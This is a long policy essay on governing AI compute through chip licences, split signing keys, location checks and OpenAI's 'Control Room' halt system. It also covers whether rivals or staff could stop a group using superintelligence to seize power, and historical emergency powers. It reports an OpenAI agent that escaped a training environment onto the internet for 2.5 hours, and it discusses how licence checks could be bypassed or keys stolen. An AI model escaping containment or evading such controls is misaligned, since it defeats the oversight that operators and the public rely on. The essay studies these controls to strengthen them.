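1. When the chip starts up or uses up its allowance, it looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks the signature, and checks that the licence carries its own identity number.
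3. It checks that the licence's number is higher than any it has used before, so that the owner can't use a licence twice.
4. It records the licence as used, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work.
5. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts until it receives another valid licence.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a variant in which the chip slows down instead of halting. Neither version needs the chip to be online, because an owner could email the identity numbers to the regulator and carry the licences into the data centre on a storage device. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore suggests that an international body could use such licences to pause AI development even on isolated machines.

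A licence could carry an expiry date instead of an allowance, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner couldn't turn back. An allowance needs no such clock, but owners can save up unused licences. A group that expected a refusal might collect several months' worth first. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. His 2025 design makes hoarding harder. The chip generates a new random number for each request, the licence works only with that number, and switching the chip off erases any remaining allowance.

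Manufacturers could add a basic system of expiring licenses to chips they have already sold by updating the firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. In 2024, Petrie estimated that this might take a year and wrote that NVIDIA's H100 chip appeared to have the necessary security features. He expected a sturdier version, built into new chips, to take two to four years.

The 2025 design is of the sturdier kind. It would scatter thousands of independent checking circuits across the chip, each controlling a small operation that the chip can't work without. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the ones next to them, whereas in most computer security an attacker needs to find only one weakness.

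### Metered models and rules inside the chip

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay, Aguirre proposes metering the use of models as well as chips. A "governor" would license a set amount of training or use, measured in time, calculations or pieces of text. If the amounts were small, a model would need almost continuous relicensing. Aguirre notes that the basic technology is familiar. Apple can lock a stolen phone remotely, and Intel and IBM have sold computing capacity that they unlock remotely.

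Aguirre's governor would by default be the company that sells the chips, though he says other arrangements are possible. Petrie thinks chip makers probably shouldn't decide who gets a licence because they have a conflict of interest. Market share is another reason, since on Stead and Hobbs's figures NVIDIA could gain the power to shut down most of the world's AI developers, several of which are designing chips to compete with it.

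Petrie, Aarne and colleagues would make permission depend on what a chip is doing. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which could inspect everything going in and out. Breaking the seal would erase the secret keys inside and could also destroy the chip. The second processor could cap the size of a training run, require safety tests during training, or encrypt a model so that it ran only on approved chips. It would also block the AI chip from operating unless the second processor received regular updates, perhaps every three months.

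A rule that applies to every chip gives officials little chance to single anybody out. A licence granted to a particular owner does give them that chance, but it also lets them respond to conduct that no chip could detect, such as a developer lying to an auditor. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI searching for security flaws, where the calculations are the same whether its owner means to repair the flaws or exploit them. The calculations for planning a coup could likewise look much like those for planning a defence against one. Licensing authorities would have to learn what the controllers were doing from auditors, whistleblowers or spies, and could then withhold the next licence.

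Owners would also need some protection from the licensing authority. Under one option in the proposal, every chip could always do certain work without a licence, such as running approved models or working in small clusters. The proposal compares these permanent permissions to a bill of rights. They would let a hospital's AI keep running when a licence lapsed. But officials couldn't reliably correct a mistake in them, and a model they had approved might turn out to be dangerous.

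### One permission for every chip

Buterin set out his version in the essay *d/acc* (January 2025). He would first try making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only with weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. If any one body didn't sign, all the chips would stop.

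The signatures wouldn't name any particular chip, so a set that worked on one would work on all. The three bodies might still try to help a favoured company by sending it the signatures in secret. Buterin suggests the chips could also require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. Once the signatures were public, every chip owner could use them.

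Under Buterin's system, the signers would have to renew permission for all data centres or for none, which would prevent favouritism because nobody could grant an exception. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, and he expects governments to exempt their own forces from ordinary safety laws. A president who wanted the army's data centres to stay on would have to leave everyone else's on too. The signers also could not shut down a president's opponents while sparing his allies.

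The same rule would make it impossible to stop one dangerous group without stopping everyone else. Suppose the directors of an AI company were about to seize power. The three bodies could cut off the company's chips only by cutting off every other covered data centre in the world, including those that banks and hospitals relied on. They would probably hesitate, and the directors would know that. Petrie's licences, which name individual chips, would let a regulator stop that company alone, but they would also let a corrupt regulator stop its honest competitor. Refusing renewal under Buterin's proposal would do less damage to everyone else if data centres had a permanent right to run approved everyday services.

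### How short the renewal period would have to be

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and uses 40% of that capacity. There are 604,800 seconds in a week, so in that time the chips would perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 604,800 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

That total is more than twice the 10²⁵ threshold at which ControlAI would require a training licence and Aguirre would require developers to report a model. A longer renewal period or a larger developer would raise the total in proportion.

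| Time between renewals | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| One week | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Four weeks | 9.7 × 10²⁵ | 9.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Thirteen weeks | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

In four weeks, the smaller developer would almost reach the 10²⁶ operations at which the FRONTIER Act would start to apply. Aguirre's proposed cap of 10²⁷ operations was higher than the total for any AI system trained by March 2025. A developer with a million chips could perform three times that many operations on a single thirteen-week licence. With a weekly licence, it would need four renewals before it passed the cap. Newer chips would shorten these times. By Aguirre's rough figures, 100 of NVIDIA's B200 chips can match 1,000 H100s at running models.

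A weekly licence might therefore interrupt a very large training run. It would do less to restrain people who had already trained a superintelligence and only needed to run it. If AI were as efficient as a human brain, by the coup report's figures the 100,000 chips could do as much work in a week as roughly 2,000 to 19 million people.

A group that already controlled a superintelligence could complete a coup before its licence expired. To prevent this, the renewal period might have to be a few hours. But Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't shut down legitimate users before engineers can restore it. Very short licences would also give the people who sign renewals little time to investigate before each decision, and many renewals would probably become automatic.

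### What split keys can do

Anyone who stole a regulator's only private key could sign unlimited licences, and an official who controlled it could shut down any owner at will. A split key would require several parties to sign. Aguirre would allow a system in which *N* out of *M* governors have to agree. Petrie suggests that two-thirds of the approved regulators might be enough, while Buterin would require all three of his international bodies.

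If *N* of *M* parties have to sign a renewal, any *M* − *N* + 1 of them can stop the chips by refusing. Forethought's six-of-nine rule for decrypting weights, for example, would let any four founding countries block decryption. A higher *N* makes it harder for controllers to get a renewal they shouldn't have, but also makes accidental shutdowns more likely.

Suppose each signer has an independent 10% chance of giving in to dangerous controllers, and a 10% chance of wrongly failing to sign when there is no danger.

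| Signatures needed | Chance that dangerous controllers get a renewal | Chance that safe users lose access |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring all three signatures gives the best protection against a takeover, but it also lets any one signer stop everything by mistake or demand something in return for signing. Real signers would have to be very reliable, because even if each failed only once in a thousand renewals, a weekly system that needed all three would have about a 14% chance of at least one accidental stop each year.

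These figures also depend on the signers being independent. If one president could dismiss all three, or if all three took advice from the controllers' own AI, a second and third signature would add little protection. Split keys work best against a thief or a single corrupt official. They can't stop the signers from conspiring, and they don't help anyone recognise when to refuse.

The key that signs the licence-checking software matters too. In Petrie's firmware version, the manufacturer holds that key. Anyone who stole it, or an employee who abused it, could produce software that skipped the check, no matter how many regulators had to sign the licences. Petrie's 2025 design avoids this by wiring the regulators' public keys into the chip's circuits. Petrie and colleagues propose that a group of states approve changes to their chips' rules.

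Signers also have to avoid losing their keys. If someone destroyed every copy, the chips would never work again. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, but the signers would have to guard each backup too.

### Location checks and OpenAI's Control Room

The Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling, is the closest Congress has come to regulating what happens inside AI chips. It mainly concerns a chip's location, which a trusted computer can check by sending the chip a message and timing its signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the round trip is less than 3,000 kilometres, so the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away.

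*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) discusses the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require security mechanisms that help show whether anyone had diverted an exported chip. The Secretary could choose periodic inspections instead of location signals. Rehman, who has no legal background, warns that inspections need to be random or at very short notice so that smugglers can't prepare for them.

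The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But in November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a sponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). The company didn't confirm his account. Congress was then considering adding the bill to its annual defence legislation.

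The requirement would cover chips that go abroad, so it wouldn't stop a developer from using American data centres to seize power in the United States. It also wouldn't make a chip stop working when permission ran out. It might still help to prepare for hardware licences, because both a location check and a licence for a specific chip require the chip to prove its identity. Researchers have built a prototype of another component of the scheme that Petrie and colleagues propose. It uses security features in existing chips to test a model without showing the model to the tester or the questions to the developer.

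OpenAI already uses software to make its own research depend on continuing permission. In September 2026, one of its AI agents got onto the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it (Stan 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). In November, the company described in *Control Room* a central system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure excludes the time it takes to notice a problem, so it isn't directly comparable to the two and a half hours.

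According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the software running a model checks whether a research job still has permission each time the job requests output. Monitoring software or staff can mark the job as stopped, which makes its later requests fail. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the models stop producing output. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs.

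Control Room is good evidence that a large developer can do its research under a system that stops by default. But OpenAI owns the machines, writes the software and decides who can cancel a job, so its leaders could exempt their own projects. To limit them, an outside body would have to supply one of the permissions, and the check for those permissions would have to run somewhere the company couldn't rewrite it, such as inside the chips.

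### Chips that don't need permission

Millions of AI chips are already in use without hardware licences, and any firmware update to add them would depend on the chips' owners installing it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty. This might persuade an ordinary company, but losing a warranty probably wouldn't deter a group about to take over a country.

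Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to make its own chips could also leave an agreement gradually by producing unrestricted ones. They propose monitoring chip factories, keeping a register of powerful chips and relying on intelligence agencies to find secret stockpiles. They expect some computing to remain outside the system whatever governments do.

In a general shutdown, the signers might give a decisive advantage to the people they were trying to stop, if those people had hidden a small stockpile of unrestricted chips. If Buterin's three bodies stopped 99% of the world's computing, a group with hidden chips amounting to just 0.5% of the original total would control half of what was still running.

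Owners might also tamper with licensed chips. Petrie's 2025 design is meant mainly to withstand a secret project with about $1 billion to spend, and he treats an attack by a state as a harder case. People who already controlled a superintelligence could have it look for weaknesses that no human engineer had found, so the protection is probably strongest before anyone has such a system.

Requiring renewed permission would become less effective as better algorithms reduced the computing power that AI needs, which is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict some research. Buterin thinks a laptop will probably be able to do what a supercomputer could do five years earlier, and he calls his proposal a stopgap.

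The system would give the keyholders great power for as long as it lasted. Petrie and colleagues accept that worldwide control over computing could be badly abused, and would reduce the danger by having several major states approve every rule. The danger would be greatest if a keyholder had a superintelligence of its own. If licences named individual chips, that keyholder could keep its own system running and let all its rivals' licences expire. To prevent that, the keyholders' chips would also need licences that someone else could refuse.

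## Whether anyone could take power back from a group that holds superintelligence

A regulator, a treaty council or a keyholder can end the controllers' use of a superintelligence only if the controllers comply or somebody can force them to. The positions described so far differ mainly on whether anybody could force them. Katzke and Futerman think a company with a strong enough system could ignore its regulator, and Herd, in arguing for a kind ruler, assumes that nobody can remove that ruler. Supporters of licensing expect courts, soldiers, staff and competitors to stay strong enough to enforce the withdrawal of a license. Political scientists have long studied the similar question of why some rulers keep to limits they could try to break.

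### When a threat to remove a ruler is credible

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) argues that limits on officials last only if officials find it in their own interest to respect them, and that citizens can create that interest only by acting together. Suppose a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups. The ruler can rob one group and share the proceeds with the other. The victims are too weak to remove the ruler alone, and the other group profits from the arrangement. But if both groups have agreed in advance which acts they will resist together, and the ruler knows it, the ruler has reason not to rob either. A constitution can help by making it obvious to everyone when the ruler has committed such an act.

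A simple condition, offered here only as an illustration, shows what has to be true for people to resist:

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *S*

Here *p* is the chance that resistance succeeds, *V* is what people gain if it does, *L* is what they lose if it fails, and *S* is the value to them of submitting. If *V* is 10, *L* is 5 and *S* is 1, people will resist only if *p* is more than 0.4.

Each person's estimate of *p* depends on what they expect other people to do. If someone resisting alone has a 10% chance of success and everyone resisting together has a 70% chance, the same population could overthrow a ruler or obey one for decades. Both outcomes are stable because people resist only if they expect others to. A constitution, a free press or a famous precedent can move a country from obedience to resistance, but none of them would help if even united resistance had only a 30% chance.

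The people best placed to remove a ruler are usually the ruler's own allies. Of the dictators who served between 1946 and 2008, about two-thirds lost power by unconstitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of those. *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models a dictator who tries to gain power at the expense of allies in the ruling coalition, while they try to deter this by threatening a coup. The threat still works in what Svolik calls a contested dictatorship, but in an established one the dictator has gained so much power that the allies can no longer carry it out. Svolik's 2012 book treats sharing power with allies and controlling the masses as separate problems, and a ruler with superintelligence would have to worry about being removed by either group.

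Councils and legislatures can make power-sharing in dictatorships more stable. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that regular meetings under agreed rules let allies see what the ruler is doing, so they are less likely to rebel over a misunderstanding. But these bodies restrain rulers only while their allies can credibly threaten to rebel, and rulers abandon them when the balance of power shifts far enough in their favor. A licensing regime has a similar weakness. Inspections and hearings could prevent a needless fight between a government and an AI company, but the company would have little reason to take part in them once it could win that fight.

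The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have used a related idea to explain why elites sometimes gave poor people the vote. An elite facing a revolution can promise to share its wealth, but it can break the promise once the threat has passed. Giving people the vote was more believable because it was harder to reverse. An AI company's promise to share control of superintelligence later is hard to believe for the same reason. The company makes the promise while it needs staff, investors and official permission, but would have to keep it when it might need none of them. Giving outsiders part of a split key beforehand would be more convincing, provided the controllers couldn't replace the chips that the key unlocks.

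### What changes when a ruler needs fewer people

Even a dictator today needs many people to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. The paper cites South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies where investment in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy within two generations.

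The police and army can refuse particular orders. They can also overthrow a government that treats them or their families too badly, or stand aside while somebody else does. AI that did their work would weaken both restraints. By improving surveillance, it could also help a government break up a protest before many people had joined. Civil servants and judges have similar discretion, since somebody has to interpret and apply every law.

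All of this lowers *p* in the condition above. Suppose a united refusal by soldiers, officials and workers would have an 80% chance of success today, and that this chance falls in proportion to the share of their work that machines take over. Resistance would stop being worthwhile when machines did half the work, long before the ruler could do without people.

People's power to stop a ruler might not decline smoothly as machines take over their work. If machines did 95% of an army's work but only people could refuel them, the people with the fuel could still stop the army. A ruler who understood this would automate refuelling first. Anyone who wanted to preserve this check would try to keep people in some tasks the machines depended on, and to make sure those people could talk to one another.

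AI could also change the other terms:

| What changes | *V* | *L* | *S* | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 5 | 1 | 40% |
| Surveillance makes failure much worse | 10 | 20 | 1 | 70% |
| The ruler makes everybody comfortable | 10 | 5 | 6 | 73% |
| Life under the ruler is as good as freedom | 10 | 5 | 10 | Nobody resists |

In this example, comfort protects the ruler about as well as fear does. This is reassuring if Herd is right that a secure ruler stays kind. But people who accepted the ruler because life was good would miss their best chance to resist. If the ruler later changed, or a crueller person took over, *S* would fall and they would want their power back, but by then *p* might be close to zero.

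*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose power, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress would continue uninterrupted in the meantime. People who lose their jobs can still vote, strike and block roads. If they did so early, while governments still needed them, they might slow the process. Kulveit and colleagues do expect some resistance, but they think competition between companies and between states would defeat most of it, because whoever refused to automate would fall behind. They also describe a milder path on which people keep getting richer while losing influence, and far fewer people would then be angry enough to protest.

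### OpenAI's board and its staff

The staff revolt that reversed Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023 fits the model well, although nobody used force. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman.

The threat was very likely to work because so many staff had signed, so *p* was high. The job offers kept *L* low, since staff who failed to bring Altman back could do similar work for another employer. The letter also solved the coordination problem, because everybody could see how many colleagues had signed.

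The revolt checked the board, though, and protected the chief executive. A regulator that tried to remove a popular AI executive could face a similar one. To stop a leader who was planning something terrible, staff would first have to find out about the plan, and many of them would be giving up valuable shares.

Now suppose that AI systems do the staff's work and that 20 people are enough to supervise them. A letter from the other 750 would be embarrassing, but the company could carry on without them. Whether the board could dismiss Altman would then depend on whose instructions the AI systems followed. If they obeyed whoever the board appointed, the directors would be in a much stronger position than they were in 2023. If they obeyed Altman, or if only he and a few friends could log in, the directors would have the legal authority to dismiss him but no way to enforce it. A licence could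 require the most capable systems to follow new management after a lawful change, and an auditor could test this by staging one.

### How far ahead the leader is

Even if a group no longer needed its own country's people, a rival with comparable AI might still resist it. The public evidence suggests leads are short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached the score of each important downloadable model. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

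Those figures grow by one each day until somebody releases a better downloadable model. The gap was 64 days when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November. It was 71 days when Llama 3.1 405B was released, 95 days for Kimi K3, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 days for Ergo. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index that combines many tests, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. The difference in scores is about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

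The largest developers have also overtaken one another. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of improvement on Epoch's index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models such as o1. OpenAI then pulled ahead, but Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025 and Anthropic took the lead. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies benefited from the same improvement in training at different times. If so, a rival can lose the lead for a year or more and still recover it, at least while the leader is improving only about twice as fast.

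These comparisons all use models that the public can buy or download. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the leader held back each model for three months and its rivals released theirs immediately, a rival that looked three months behind would be six months behind. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) describes a huge improvement in OpenAI's underlying models between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and a further gap to an unreleased internal model.

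Outsiders know about that internal model because OpenAI chose to tell them. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, says the company hesitated to publish its measurements because they show competitors where it stands. Rivals need that information to act as a check, and a group planning to seize power would be the least likely to provide it.

### How quickly a lead could grow

The measurements that Pachocki published also suggest that progress may be speeding up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed them for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The data measure how well each of 13 models predicted OpenAI code that had been kept out of training. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR included the unreleased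 internal model in its chart but not in this calculation.

One explanation is that AI has started to speed up AI research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary one. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, a company that fixed an old problem and had plenty of unused computing power would make a few large jumps and then slow down again. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

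Broader tests of ability don't show the same sudden change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December METR published a hypothesis to explain this. The hypothesis is that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work on a problem, so a model could become much better at prediction without a matching improvement in its test scores.

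Perplexity can miss a lot of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's curve, raised the same limitation. There is therefore good evidence that one ingredient has sped up sevenfold, but only weak evidence that AI as a whole is improving several times faster.

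A speed-up matters for the balance of power mainly if the leader gets it and the others don't. Suppose the leader starts three months ahead, measured in progress at the old pace. If only the leader becomes five times as fast, in six months it makes 30 months of progress while its rivals make six. Its lead grows to 3 + 30 − 6 = 27 months.

| Who speeds up | Lead after six months, if the speed-up is twofold | Lead after six months, if it is fivefold |
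|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 months | 3 months |
| Everyone at once | 3 months | 3 months |
| Each rival, on reaching the level where the leader sped up | 6 months | 15 months |
| Only the leader | 9 months | 27 months |

A 27-month lead in December 2026 would be like having that month's best models while everyone else still used those of September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. If rivals can make the same discoveries, they would begin to speed up three months after the leader, so the third row is probably more realistic than the fourth. They might start sooner by hiring the leader's staff or stealing its weights. But the leader might use those three months to stop them from catching up, for instance by persuading its government to restrict their access to chips.

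To gain power from its technical lead, the group would also have to turn better AI into weapons, money or political influence. Factories and armies change more slowly than software, which could give rivals time to respond, although their own governments and courts would be slow too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the past century's technology arrives ten times as fast while people think and meet at their usual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. At that pace, the 231 days in the licensing example above would contain more than six years of technical progress. The paper concludes that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the acceleration begins.

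Rivals may also prefer to make a deal. Two companies with equally good AI could each stop the other from taking over, or they could agree to share power between themselves. Competition protects the public only if at least one competitor is willing to fight for the public or needs its support to win.

### Whether rival states would sabotage a bid for dominance

Governments have stronger reasons than companies to prevent a rival from dominating the world, and they can use force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, argue that governments would use it. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because those rivals would be in danger whether the state kept control of the AI or lost it.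 The threat of sabotage should deter states from trying. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

A rival could start by spying on the project's staff and messages. It could then bribe or blackmail an insider to tamper with the training data, or hack the software so that the finished model performed poorly and nobody knew why. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually fire missiles at the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. Burying the data centre would offer some protection, but construction would take three to five times as long and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. The data centre would still need human staff, whom a rival could recruit.

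The plan includes measures to stop this from turning into a war. Governments would tell one another which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that states did not attack sites that were only running ordinary services such as chatbots. AI systems might carry out the inspections, examining secret code and reporting only whether it broke the rules. States could also build jointly controlled off-switches, which would be a much safer way to stop a project than sabotage. The threat of an attack would give them a reason to agree to joint control.

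Deterrence depends on rivals recognising the danger in time, and the argument over OpenAI's curve shows how hard that could be. The company published its measurements, and well-informed people still disagreed about whether they showed AI speeding up its own development, a backlog clearing or a quirk of the data. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make the same judgement about a project trying to mislead it. Acting too early could start an unnecessary war, and waiting too long could mean facing a superintelligence that could defend itself.

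The Cold War analogy is also weaker than it looks. Nuclear deterrence mostly threatened retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first, in peacetime, because of what a rival might soon be able to do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two precedents: the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries got the bomb. Their other example, the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, shows that states do sabotage weaker rivals in secret, but it is less informative about what they would do to a nuclear power.

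The condition for resistance helps explain why people disagree about this. Suppose failure could mean nuclear war, so that *L* is 100 instead of 5. With *V* at 10 and *S* at 1, a state would attack only if it were at least 92% sure of success, and MAIM would rarely deter anyone. But Hendrycks and colleagues think that submitting to a rival with superintelligence would also be a disaster. If *S* were −50, a 46% chance of success would be enough. The threat is therefore most believable when governments think they are about to lose everything, which is also when a mistake would be most dangerous.

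The leader's progress could weaken this check too. Its AI might find the insiders, repair the software and keep copies of the weights in many places, so each month of delay would lower a rival's chance of success. Better algorithms would also make its data centres easier to hide. A rival 27 months behind would be much less able to hack the project than one three months behind, although it could still threaten the leader's cities with nuclear weapons until the leader found a defence against them.

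Sabotage between states would also do little to help people whose own government a small group had taken over. China might attack an American project that was about to dominate the world, but it would have no obvious reason to care which Americans ran a weaker one. A group that seized power in the United States could keep its AI below the level that would provoke an attack and still have more than enough power to control the country. China might even prefer to deal with a small group that had promised to leave it alone.

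## How temporary grants of political power have ended

Nobody has yet had to take a superintelligence away from its controllers, but many societies have given a ruler exceptional power for a limited time and then wanted it back. The cases are easier to compare if we ask what the ruler received, who could end the arrangement, what the ruler controlled by the time it was due to end, and what happened then. The best-known cases mostly went badly, so surveys of hundreds of presidents and dictatorships are a useful check on whether those cases are typical.

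### Rome before and after its generals had their own armies

The Roman Republic normally had two consuls, each of whom could block the other. In an emergency, usually at the Senate's request, one consul named a dictator whom neither could block. The dictator served for at most six months, and custom required him to leave sooner if he finished the job. According to the historian Livy, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned on the sixteenth day. Livy wrote more than 400 years later, so much of the story may be legend.

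Roman records list more than 70 dictatorships between about 500 and 202 BC, with no well-attested case of a dictator refusing to leave office. A dictator was hard to dismiss early, but the consuls and the Senate remained in place during his term. Dictators' soldiers were citizens who served for a campaign and went home to their farms. Many dictators also had modest tasks, such as holding an election, which gave them little opportunity to become tyrants.

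Rome then went 120 years without a dictator. Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, after capturing the city with his own army. A new law gave him power to remake the state, with no time limit. By then, generals were recruiting poorer men who depended on their commander for loot and land. Sulla had hundreds of his enemies killed and settled tens of thousands of his veterans on confiscated land. Nobody could have forced him out, yet he gave up the dictatorship by 79 BC and retired to the country.

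Herd hopes that secure rulers become less dangerous, and Sulla is a better example of this than most. But before he resigned as dictator, he had killed his opponents and rewritten the constitution to his liking, and his veterans would probably have fought for him again.

Julius Caesar's first dictatorship, in 49 BC, lasted eleven days. His later appointments were for one year, then ten years, then life. He had won a civil war with legions loyal to him, and he had filled the Senate with his supporters, so the people who extended his power owed him their positions. In March 44 BC, a group of senators stabbed him to death. Rome abolished the dictatorship soon afterwards, but the next commander could still use the armies. After more civil war, Caesar's heir Augustus ruled alone without the title.

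### Germany's enabling acts of 1923 and 1933

Germany's parliament, the Reichstag, had handed over its lawmaking powers before Hitler and got them back. In October 1923, during the hyperinflation, it let Gustav Stresemann's cabinet issue economic and social decrees until the end of March 1924, or until the parties in the government changed. The Social Democrats left the coalition a few weeks later, so the powers lapsed. A second act, in December, gave the next cabinet similar powers, which ended on schedule after about ten weeks. The Reichstag still contained rival parties that could bring down a chancellor, and it had brought down Stresemann in November 1923.

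The Enabling Act of March 1933 went further by letting Hitler's cabinet make laws without the Reichstag, even laws that departed from the constitution. The act was due to expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another government replaced the existing one. It passed by 444 votes to 94, with storm troopers in the building and all 81 Communist deputies in custody, in hiding or abroad.

The drafters of Germany's 1933 Enabling Act left out a condition from the 1923 act, under which the cabinet lost its powers if the governing parties changed. The omission soon mattered, because Hitler's main coalition partner, Alfred Hugenberg, resigned in June 1933. Under the 1923 wording, his party's departure would have ended the cabinet's powers, although someone would have had to dare to invoke the condition.

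By 1937, Hitler had abolished or taken control of every institution that might have stopped the renewal of the Enabling Act. His government had banned all other parties in July 1933 and later abolished the chamber that represented the German states. When President Hindenburg died in August 1934, Hitler took over his powers, and the armed forces swore an oath to Hitler personally. A Reichstag made up of his followers renewed the act in 1937 and 1939, and he extended it by decree in 1943. The arrangement ended only with Germany's defeat in the Second World War, and the Allied occupiers repealed the act in September 1945.

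### India's emergency and the election that ended it

In June 1975, an Indian court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice and cancelled her election to parliament. Amid calls for her resignation, she had the president declare an emergency. Her government detained more than 100,000 people without trial and censored the press. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that the detainees could not challenge their detention.

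The emergency needed Parliament's approval within two months, but could then continue indefinitely. Gandhi's Congress party had a large majority there, and many opposition members were in prison. Parliament twice postponed the election due in early 1976, but in January 1977 Gandhi called one for March. Historians disagree about her reasons, and she may have believed reports that she would win. Congress lost heavily, she lost her own seat, and the emergency ended on 21 March.

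Gandhi had not abolished the opposition parties, and a senior minister defected to them shortly before the vote. Officials counted the ballots honestly. The army had stayed out of politics and gave no sign that it would keep her in office after she lost. But nobody had forced her to hold the election, so the case provides little evidence of whether anyone could have removed her if she had kept postponing it.

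In 1978, India's new parliament amended the constitution to make emergency rule harder to repeat. An emergency would lapse after six months unless both houses renewed it by a special majority, and a simple majority in the lower house could end it at any time. Indira Gandhi won the next election and became prime minister again in January 1980.

### How American emergencies came to last for decades

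Declaring a national emergency gives a US president powers set out in other laws, such as the power to freeze foreigners' property. In the early 1970s, a Senate committee found that four old emergencies were still in force. Little writes on History.com that one was Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933. About 470 provisions of federal law gave presidents extra powers in an emergency.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 cancelled those four and set rules for new ones. The watchdog group POGO describes three main safeguards. An emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it. Congress would consider every six months whether to end it. Congress could also end it at any time with a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and no presidential signature.

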